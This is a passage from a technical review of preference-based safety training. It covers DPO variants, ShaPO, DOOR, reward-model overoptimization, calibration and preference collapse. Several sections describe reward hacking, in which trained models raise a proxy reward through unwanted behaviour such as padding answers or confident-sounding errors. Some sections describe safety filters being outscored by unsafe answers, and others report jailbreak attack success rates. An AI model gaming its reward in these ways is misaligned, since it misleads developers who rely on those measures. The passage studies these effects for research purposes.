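A better test of the margin would be to train with standard DPO for longer, or with a smaller β, until its margins matched those of Staged-Competence. If the harmful response rates then matched too, the order of the pairs would matter only because it widens margins. If they didn't, the model must learn something from the curriculum that the margin doesn't measure.

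### Making safe behavior less sensitive to the weights

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also reports both strong margin growth and low attack success. Its method, ShaPO, is meant to find weights that can change slightly without undoing the safety training. It first trains a linear classifier to distinguish safe from unsafe answers using the model's internal activity, then selects the 1% of neurons most closely aligned with that distinction. At every fifth training step, it shifts those neurons' weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights.

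This procedure should widen margins by itself. If the shift lowers a pair's margin by 2, the gradient weight rises exactly as it would with a target margin of 2. ShaPO therefore acts somewhat like a target margin that is larger for pairs whose margins are fragile. In Yang and colleagues' plots, training margins grew most for the ShaPO versions on the four models they tested.

The ShaPO experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K for training and four other safety benchmarks for testing. On Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 22.9% with DPO, 1.4% with ShaPO using preference pairs alone, and 0.7% with a version of ShaPO that adds a reward model. Most of this difference comes from the loss that ShaPO builds on. The best results build on Dr.DPO, an existing variant of DPO designed to tolerate unreliable data, which reached 2.1% without ShaPO. The next table shows the effects separately, using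 one of the two judges.

| Starting loss | Alone | With a reward model | With a reward model and ShaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.8% | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.3% |

Without the reward model, ShaPO reduced plain DPO's rate from 28.8% to 26.3%. Shifting all weights instead of the selected ones gave 26.8%, and shifting random ones gave 28.6%. So ShaPO helps consistently, but its own contribution is small unless the starting loss already works well. Yang and colleagues don't report an over-refusal rate. They cite higher win rates as evidence that the models weren't overly cautious, but these win rates measure safety, so a model that refused everything might also score well.

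The theory behind ShaPO concerns weights, not prompts. Near a point where training has settled, shifting the weights by a distance δ raises the loss by at most about ½λδ², where λ is the largest curvature. The shift needed to push the loss L past a danger threshold T is then about

√(2(T − L)/λ)

On Llama 3 8B, measured curvature was 15.0 for DPO and 6.2 for ShaPO. With the same loss, ShaPO's lower curvature would allow a weight shift about 1.5 times as large. The formula doesn't directly explain better results on unfamiliar prompts, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. It is more relevant to later fine-tuning, which does. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that DPO gave lower attack success than several methods that steer a model's internal activity, and that its safety transferred best between kinds of harm. But DPO also showed the largest absolute increase in attack success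 after fine-tuning on harmless data.

IPO pulls wide margins back, yet in Yang and colleagues' baselines its average attack success rate differed from DPO's by less than 3 points on all four models and was lower on three. This conflicts with Cherednichenko and Klypa's finding that IPO made models only slightly safer. Yang and colleagues' runs may have been too short for DPO's margins to go far beyond IPO's target, in which case the two losses would behave much alike.

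### How deep into a response safety training reaches

In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. A trained model can therefore open with a refusal but still be almost as likely as before to continue a harmful answer once that answer has begun. The reward margin sums contributions from all tokens, so a wide margin can come entirely from the opening words.

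Kumar and colleagues measured this on 200 unsafe answers by comparing each token's log-probability before and after training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, standard DPO lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3 per token and Staged-Competence by 9.0. They consider this deeper suppression a mechanism behind the better resistance to attacks. However, the suppression summed over a whole answer is the fall in that answer's log-probability, which is one of the two parts of the reward margin. That sum was about three times as large with Staged-Competence, so the deeper suppression is largely the same wider margin, broken down by position. The breakdown does show that the extra margin didn't come only from the opening tokens.

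In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the DPO loss limits how well a model learns to refuse. As the margin grows, the loss pushes the preferred answer up less, even if the margin grew only because the harmful answer became less likely. In the example that opened this section, the refusal became less likely, yet its gradient weight fell from 0.5 to 0.047. At β = 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the margin would be 15 and the weight almost zero.

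Their alternative, DOOR, drops the comparison between the two answers and trains on each separately:

loss = −log π(y₊) − (2/β) · log σ(−β · log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)])

DOOR's first term raises the probability of the refusal at full strength throughout training. DOOR also applies this term when a harmful answer has already begun, so that the model learns to stop partway. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer below its level under the reference model, then fades. The total loss also includes an ordinary training term on harmless examples, to preserve general ability. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing.

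The table shows simple averages over four kinds of attack. SFT here means training on the refusals alone. SFT, DPO and DOOR all received the same extra examples of partly written harmful answers.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: attack success | Llama 3 8B: XSTest refusals | Gemma 2 2B: attack success | Gemma 2 2B: XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.3% | 40.9% | 29.7% | 42.2% |
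| SFT | 21.5% | 39.6% | 17.3% | 40.0% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 45.6% | 17.6% | 43.8% |
| DOOR | 18.3% | 40.7% | 16.4% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 16.6% | 44.0% | 11.9% | 44.0% |

DOOR was safer than DPO on both models and refused fewer XSTest prompts, though the gain on Gemma was small. SFT has no margin in its loss but did slightly better than DPO on average. Even before training, the XSTest refusal rates are far higher than the near-zero rates in Kumar and colleagues' study. Zhao and colleagues may have counted refusals across the whole test, which includes harmful prompts that a model should refuse.

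Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each model had moved from the original at each token position. DPO mainly changed the first few tokens, while methods that trained directly on refusals changed later tokens too. After a harmful beginning, DPO even made the tokens of safe answers less likely than they were in the original model, another case of likelihood displacement. The models that moved furthest resisted attacks best, and the researchers conclude that robustness requires moving further from the original model. This fits the alternative explanation for Staged-Competence, but here too the methods differed in training objective as well as distance.

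Longer training helped much less. Most of the resistance to attacks appeared in the first of ten passes through the data. During later passes, models trained with DPO lost more general ability than models trained directly on refusals.

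## Reward models, long optimization and reward hacking

Long training can reduce a model's general ability. Worse, the measured reward can keep rising while the answers deteriorate. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward through behavior that the developers didn't want, such as padding answers because raters tended to prefer long ones. Developers can't detect this from the reward or the reward margin alone, so they need to compare the proxy reward that training increases with a more trusted measure that training never uses.

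### Tracking a proxy against a trusted reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built an experiment around these two measures. Human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and called it the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimized language models against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

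One of their prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest proxy score went to a description of a tornado. That score was almost four times as high as the sponge's, but the gold score was −0.34. Single prompts are noisy, so the main results are averages over many.

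Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The average gold reward followed these curves, with constants a and b fitted to each proxy:

- best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold reward, 1.25, at d = 2.5, and the gain has disappeared by d = 5. In the experiments, larger proxies and more preference data reduced the decline. Training a proxy four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

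Random noise in the proxy doesn't easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then expected to be 2 points above average in gold reward. Further optimization would raise the gold reward half as much as the proxy reward, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

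The size of the proxy's margins can't cause the decline in best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores matters. Doubling every score doubles every margin but doesn't change which answer is selected. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, doubling the scores has the same effect on the optimum as halving the penalty coefficient β, so the language model moves further from the reference model. Larger margins can therefore cause over-optimization indirectly.

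KL divergence is an imperfect basis for comparing models. Reinforcement learning required far more of it than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Some changes to a model also increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. Comparing models at equal divergence is therefore most informative when they were trained with the same method.

### Adding a margin to a reward model

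A separate reward model can also be trained with a target margin γ, which its loss subtracts from the gap between the two scores, as ODPO's and SimPO's losses do. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, set γ according to how strongly annotators preferred the better answer. The four levels of preference received targets of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in one version and 3, 2, 1 and 0 in another. The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs where one answer was clearly better, and the larger targets helped more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the margin as a common extension.

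The margin term also pushed Llama 2's reward scores toward two extremes, especially with the larger targets. If a language model later trains on these scores with a KL coefficient of β = 0.5, a score gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², or about 7, at the optimum, and a gap of 3 multiplies it by e⁶, or about 400. The margin term therefore weakens the KL penalty unless developers rescale the scores or raise β. The Llama 2 comparison covered only the reward model's accuracy and scores, so it can't show whether the wider gaps led to better answers.

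In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade how strong the preferences were in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Training the reward model with targets based on these grades raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on the ordinary test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had graded.

They also tried a method that needs no grades. If a pair's margin is below the average for its batch, that average becomes the pair's target. The targets rise as the margins widen, so the loss keeps pushing these pairs toward wider margins, whereas the ordinary loss pushes less as margins grow. This method improved accuracy in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets. The median gain was only about 0.7 points, and the largest, 6.3 points, came from the smallest model.

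More accurate reward models still had a limit on optimization. When Qin and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 256 answers, the win rate for one language model peaked at 64 answers with a small reward model and at 8 with a larger one, then leveled off or fell slightly. The test used 500 prompts, so a slight fall could be due to chance.

### Small margins make learning slow

The best argument for wide margins in a reward model is that they speed up learning. In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from differences in reward between its own answers. If the reward model gives those answers nearly equal scores, the language model learns slowly, even when the answers are ranked perfectly.

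Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance:

variance = ½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

Here y and y′ are two answers that the language model samples independently for the same prompt. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to variance^(−1/3), where the variance is that of the reward. If every reward gap between answers shrinks to a tenth of its size, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and this minimum time becomes about 4.6 times as long.

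Reward variance depends on both the reward model and what the language model writes. Suppose the language model either refuses or writes a working poison recipe, and the refusal scores 6 points higher. If the model refuses half the time, the variance is 9. If it refuses 99.9% of the time, the variance is 0.036. So a wide margin on a preference pair is of little use for reinforcement learning if the language model almost never writes one of the two answers.

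To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several rewards on a common scale. A strong reward model supplied the gold reward. For one test, they compressed the gaps between its scores but kept the scores in the same order.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
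| Proxy trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the compressed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy worked better than the gold reward itself. Across the reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from only a handful of reward models.

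The compressed reward is the cleanest test of margin size here because it ranks every pair of answers exactly as the gold reward does. Its smaller margins slowed learning. The proxies' early advantage didn't last, and in longer runs with a proxy, the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Proxies that were accurate on UltraFeedback's answers but not on the model's own tended to cause reward hacking.

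Wide margins speed up learning whether or not the reward favors the right answers, as a second experiment shows. Of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every language model tested, and training with it raised the proxy reward most. But it was also inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise to match.

### The same curves without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO has this problem too, even though it doesn't query a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. Their trusted measure was the win rate as judged by GPT-4. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results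 well. Runs that allowed the most divergence reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" compared DPO with IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss is max(0, 1 − m), where m is the reward margin, so a pair stops contributing once its margin reaches 1. SLiC still over-optimized about as much as DPO did, so removing the incentive for ever wider margins isn't enough to prevent over-optimization.

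The reason may be that the reward margin includes β. SLiC and IPO had the same target margin in every run, but a smaller β let the model move much further to reach it. These runs therefore roughly compare different distances at the same target margin, although the margins they reached could have differed. They suggest that moving further does more damage than a larger reward margin.

IPO over-optimized less and usually stayed closer to the reference model. The largest IPO model showed little or no decline. Shrinking wide margins may therefore help in cases where merely ceasing to widen them doesn't. Model size also mattered, since the smallest models moved furthest from the reference model and began to decline almost immediately.

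Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between preference accuracy and win rate, and the training loss didn't predict win rate any better. Correcting for answer length improved some results but didn't remove the decline in win rate, so length wasn't the only feature the models exploited.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which gold rewards follow a normal distribution. Measured in standard deviations of the gold reward, the average gain can't exceed

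√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence from the initial model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise this limit.

With p = 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 and the useful divergence from 7.1 to 13.3. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to the prompt, 300,000 comparisons support no more optimization than 300 fully relevant ones. Even a large dataset may therefore justify little optimization on prompts unlike those it covers.

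Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, even when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers. They did not use human preferences or further train a language model.

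Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most for safety. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that sample N answers, remove those a safety model rejects, and return the remaining answer with the highest reward. Suppose each sampled answer has a 1% chance of being unsafe, passing the filter, and outscoring every safe answer that the filter accepts. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then at least 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500. In their language-model experiments, unsafe results increased because an unsafe answer became more likely to outrank all the safe ones.

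Limiting a policy's distance from the filtered answers reduces this problem but does not remove it. If 1% of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe, a policy whose χ² divergence (another measure of distance) from those answers is at most 1 returns an unsafe answer at most 11% of the time, however large N is. Wachi and colleagues construct such a policy by penalizing the divergence with a coefficient β, which keeps the divergence at or below the range of reward scores divided by β. Doubling the scores doubles this limit, so larger margins again permit more distance. Even a policy that never departs from the filtered answers returns an unsafe one 1% of the time, because the filter's errors remain.

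### DPO's implicit reward on unfamiliar answers

A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is β times the change in the response's log-probability, and the reward margin is the difference between two such rewards. An explicit reward model instead computes the reward by multiplying the network's embedding of the prompt and response by a vector of weights. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) is one of several early studies that found implicit rewards less accurate than explicit ones, especially on data unlike the training data.

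*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the type of shift matters. The researchers trained explicit and implicit rewards on the same pairs, in which the preferred answer agreed with a statement and the other disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, but implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so widening the margin on the original wording had reversed the preference on the new wording.

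The reversal happens because making "Yes" more probable can lower the probability of "Sure", which fits the same place in an answer, and making "No" less probable can raise the probability of "Nope". The implicit reward depends on these probabilities, so "Sure" can end up below "Nope" even though the margin between "Yes" and "No" is wide. An explicit reward avoids this problem if the network gives "Yes" and "Sure" similar embeddings. The safety risk is that DPO lowers the probability of one wording of a harmful answer but not of another.

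The difference was less extreme on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback, then tested them on paraphrased and translated answers and on math and code. Explicit rewards ranked the paraphrases and translations better, and usually the familiar data too. Implicit rewards did equally well or better on math and code. The explicit rewards had consistently larger margins, even after the researchers divided the margins by the standard deviation of the scores, so larger normalized margins didn't guarantee better rankings in an unfamiliar subject.

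A model can also rank answers correctly without being able to write a correct one. In another of their experiments, the prompts described networks of points, and the correct answer was a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward did, but the language model it was computed from wrote no correct routes. At β = 0.1, a model can reach a margin of 1 on every pair without making correct answers more than about 22,000 times as likely as before. If their combined probability started at 10⁻²⁰, the model would still almost never write one.

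## Measurements of confidence and diversity

A reward margin of m implies that a share σ(m) of raters prefers the first response. Researchers can therefore check the size of a margin as well as its sign by measuring calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They can also measure how confident the model is in the answers it writes and how much those answers vary. This confidence and variety can change a great deal while preference accuracy stays the same.

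### What a calibrated margin would be

If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the calibrated margin is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A margin of 5 would imply 99.3%.

Even the calibrated margin makes the model choose A far more than 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, reaching this margin multiplies the odds of A over B by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, so a model that initially chose A and B equally often would choose A 99.98% of the time. The margin can therefore accurately predict how raters split even when the model almost never chooses the minority's preferred answer.

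In practice, margins often grow well past the calibrated size. In the training log of Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, an open chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, the average margin on held-out pairs rose from 0.23 to 3.80 over three passes through the data, while preference accuracy ended at 78%, only 5 points above its first recorded value. The held-out loss was lowest, at 0.496, about a fifth of the way through the first pass. It ended at 0.750, worse than the 0.693 of an untrained model, even though the training loss had fallen to about 0.01.

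The high loss comes from confident mistakes. A pair with a margin of −5 adds 5.0 to the loss, while a pair with a margin of 5 adds only 0.007. If the model had ranked 78% of pairs correctly with a margin of 1.27 and the rest wrongly with a margin of −1.27, its loss would have been 0.53. Zephyr clearly overfitted by this measure, yet it was the highest-ranked 7-billion-parameter chat model on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval when it was released. Overconfidence about preferences evidently doesn't prevent good answers to ordinary requests.

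Two related runs show that the size of the margin is not very informative by itself. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2* had a larger margin than Zephyr, 4.11, but at β = 0.2 this requires a relative log-probability change of only 21, compared with 38 for Zephyr. Its accuracy was 76.6% and its loss 0.790. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, which trains a small set of added weights, had an average margin of 0.66, an accuracy of 74.2% and a loss of 0.547. Measured by loss, it predicted preferences better than Zephyr with about a sixth of the margin, though the two setups differ in other ways.

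### Confident errors after post-training

A model's confidence matters for safety because many systems send only uncertain answers to a person for review. *The Alignment Paradox* compared five base models, which have had only pretraining, with their instruction-tuned versions, which have also had post-training (all later stages of training). Each model answered 22,267 factual questions. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

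| Model | High-confidence errors, base | High-confidence errors, instruction-tuned | Ratio | Share of high-confidence answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 | 4% → 23% |

Confident correct answers also became 1.7 to 3.6 times as common, but confident errors increased much faster. When a base model was at least 95% confident, it was right about 97% of the time. Annotators checked 500 of the instruction-tuned models' confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real mistakes. The exact ratios are less certain than the direction of the effect, because counts for the same model differ between the paper's tables. The tables are also inconsistent about whether post-training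 raised or lowered accuracy.

Some of the increase comes from the prompt format. The instruction-tuned models received each question in a chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. As a control, the researchers also gave three of these models the questions without the template.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, chat template | Instruction-tuned, bare question |
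|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, so the template can't be the whole cause. But removing it eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama, which doesn't support the paper's claim that the changed weights caused most of the increase. The control was also imperfect, because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two solved examples that the bare question lacked.

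The researchers also recorded the logit margin, the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens. A logit margin of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. Unlike the reward margin, it involves no preference pair, reference model or β. They measured it at the first token of the answer in Tülu 3, an open version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage.

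| Stage | High-confidence errors | First-token logit margin | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 1.26 | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 1.47 | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 1.78 | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 2.02 | 1.94 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, whose loss contains no preference margin, accounts for a quarter of the added errors and almost half of the fall in entropy. DPO accounts for 46% of the added errors and 40% of the fall in entropy. Preference training therefore contributed heavily to a change that began before it and continued in the last stage, which uses rewards from automatic checks of the answers.

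Zephyr's first-token logit margin fell slightly during supervised fine-tuning, from 1.59 to 1.47, then rose to 3.85 during DPO. Its held-out reward margin was 3.80, but the similarity is a coincidence. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop to 13 is misleading because the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, and ordinary variation in wording lowered its average token probability. At a confidence threshold of 0.80, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model.

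The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the final scoring step to the output of earlier layers, to find where in the network the confidence arises. In Mistral 7B, logit margins stayed near zero through about the first 85% of the layers and then grew past 4. The analysis covered only answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95, and correct and incorrect answers followed much the same path, so the network seems to reach high confidence through late growth in general. Post-training greatly increased the number of wrong answers given with high confidence, but the logit lens doesn't show whether wider reward margins were responsible.

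Comparing released models can't settle that either. A base model and its instruction-tuned version differ in fine-tuning data, prompt format, preference pairs and often reinforcement learning, and most releases don't include a record of reward margins. Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages can separate the effects of the stages, but it can't separate the effect of the margin from that of everything else that changes within a stage. Zephyr has both a margin log and confidence measurements, but one model isn't enough to establish a relationship between them.

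Among frontier developers, Meta tested target margins in a reward model for Llama 2, and OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF. Neither company's report relates the language model's own reward margins to its behavior on unfamiliar prompts. The detailed margin logs above come from Hugging Face, which develops open models.

### Capping the margin

*The Alignment Paradox* also includes an experiment that changes the margin directly. Its bounded version of DPO uses the loss

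−log σ(min(m, M)), with M = 3.8 · e^(−H / ln V)

Here H is the entropy of the reference model's first token and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. When a pair's margin m reaches the ceiling M, the pair's gradient becomes zero, so training stops widening the margin. Unlike IPO's fixed target, the ceiling doesn't pull back a margin that exceeds it. The ceiling is slightly lower for prompts on which the reference model is uncertain. At Mistral's average entropy of about 0.9, it is 3.5.

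The researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for ten passes. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into ten bins by confidence.

| Passes | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, bounded | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, bounded | Calibration error, DPO | Calibration error, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
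| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 45.8% | 47.5% | 0.354 | 0.298 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The largest reduction, 35.3%, was measured after eight passes. After one pass, it was only 2.4%. Zephyr's developers used three passes, so the 35.3% figure describes unusually long training. Stopping plain DPO after one pass would have given 1,630 errors, close to the bounded model's 1,559 after eight, and a lower calibration error. Even with the ceiling, calibration error kept rising while accuracy stayed flat, so the ceiling only slowed the growth of overconfidence.

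After ten passes, the bounded model scored slightly higher than plain DPO on MMLU (62.7% vs. 61.8%) and on grade-school math problems (51.6% vs. 49.5%). But the paper reports no win rates or tests on harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the ceiling weakens the behavior that preference training is meant to teach.

Limiting margins helps when long training inflates them, but other runs show that a smaller margin doesn't reliably mean fewer confident errors. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the number of confident errors after one pass of plain DPO from 1,595 to 1,701, which fits the idea that distance from the reference model matters. Replacing UltraFeedback with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data lowered the peak training margin from 36.7 to 9.0, yet errors rose from 1,630 to 1,718. On Qwen3 8B, logit margins didn't grow uncontrollably under DPO, and the ceiling made almost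 no difference.

### Restoring calibration

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while the other two made calibration worse. But the DPO pairs were unusual because the dispreferred response to math and trivia questions was an empty string, so the model could widen the margin without learning anything about which answers are right.

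Preference training can also make a model worse at noticing its mistakes. Before DPO, a model in *Forward versus Backward* (2026) flagged 67.8% of its own errors when it checked its answers, but afterwards it flagged only about 45%. One possible cause the paper suggests is that learning to favor answers marked as correct raises confidence in general.

Several methods reduce the damage:

- *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model again after DPO or RLHF, using knowledge from the relevant subject. This lowers confidence in wrong answers much more than it raises confidence in right ones.
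- *TUR-DPO* (2026) reduces the influence of uncertain pairs during preference training. It lowered calibration error compared with DPO, most of all among the most confident answers.
- Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, keep the implicit rewards on the same scale as the true rewards. This calibrates the reward, which, as the 70% example shows, doesn't by itself calibrate the answers.

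The choice of pairs may matter more than the loss. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses ordinary DPO to improve calibration, with pairs of responses that make the same claims but state different levels of confidence. The preferred response states the more accurate levels, so widening the margin trains the model to express doubt where it should. By contrast, the reward models used in RLHF often favor confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, according to earlier work reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), so a confident tone is another shortcut to a high reward.

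Stated confidence is still unreliable in some current models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence was not a useful indicator of whether the judgment was right. This was one narrow task, and stated confidence can differ from the token probabilities measured in the Mistral and Llama experiments.

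### Preference collapse

The 70% example also predicts a loss of diversity. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. They prove that this can happen even when the reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly, so better preference data can't remove the problem. Stopping training early can reduce it, but the optimum that training moves toward is still biased.

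Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The model that maximizes average reward plus entropy gives each response a probability proportional to e^r. If A scores 0.85 higher than B, A is 0.7/0.3 times as likely as B, matching the raters' preferences. For language models, they use a variant restricted to responses that resemble natural text. This variant reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. The model also reproduces the reward model's errors.

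Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reference model and locate the problem in the structure of the KL penalty. The penalty combines two terms:

−β · KL = β · (entropy of the trained model) − β · (cross-entropy with the reference model)

The entropy term rewards varied answers, and the cross-entropy term rewards answers that the reference model considers likely. One coefficient controls both, so a small β that frees the model from the reference model also removes most of the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy term its own coefficient, α. If a share p of raters prefers A, the optimal odds of A over B become

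(reference odds)^(β/α) · (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α = β gives DPO. The table shows how often the optimal model picks A when p is 70%, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives A and B equal probability.

| α | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (DPO) | 99.98% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% |
| 1 | 70% |

Plain DPO with β = 1 would also give 70% here, but it would preserve the reference model's bias. If the reference model favored B by 20 to 1, DPO with β = 1 would pick A only 10% of the time. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the figure is 63%.

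In theory, raising α shrinks the differences between responses' log-probabilities without changing their order, so it comes close to testing the effect of the size of these differences alone. On Mistral 7B, DPO worsened calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks compared with the starting model. Larger values of α brought calibration error below the starting model's and kept accuracy similar. The method also gave more diverse answers at a given quality than raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to add randomness.

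Increasing α made outputs more diverse but eventually lowered their quality. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium math problems, but on the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts allowed, the new method solved 10% more than DPO. Slocum and colleagues found that α values between DPO's and 1 worked best, possibly because much of the disagreement in preference data is noise that a model shouldn't reproduce.

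Proportional representation is also a poor goal for dangerous requests. If 80% of raters preferred a refusal to a working poison recipe, a model that started out equally likely to give either response would, with α = 1, write the recipe 20% of the time. A developer wants the model to collapse onto the refusal here, but the same kind of collapse misrepresents opinions about income inequality, so a single α can't suit both prompts.

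### Better generalization with less variety

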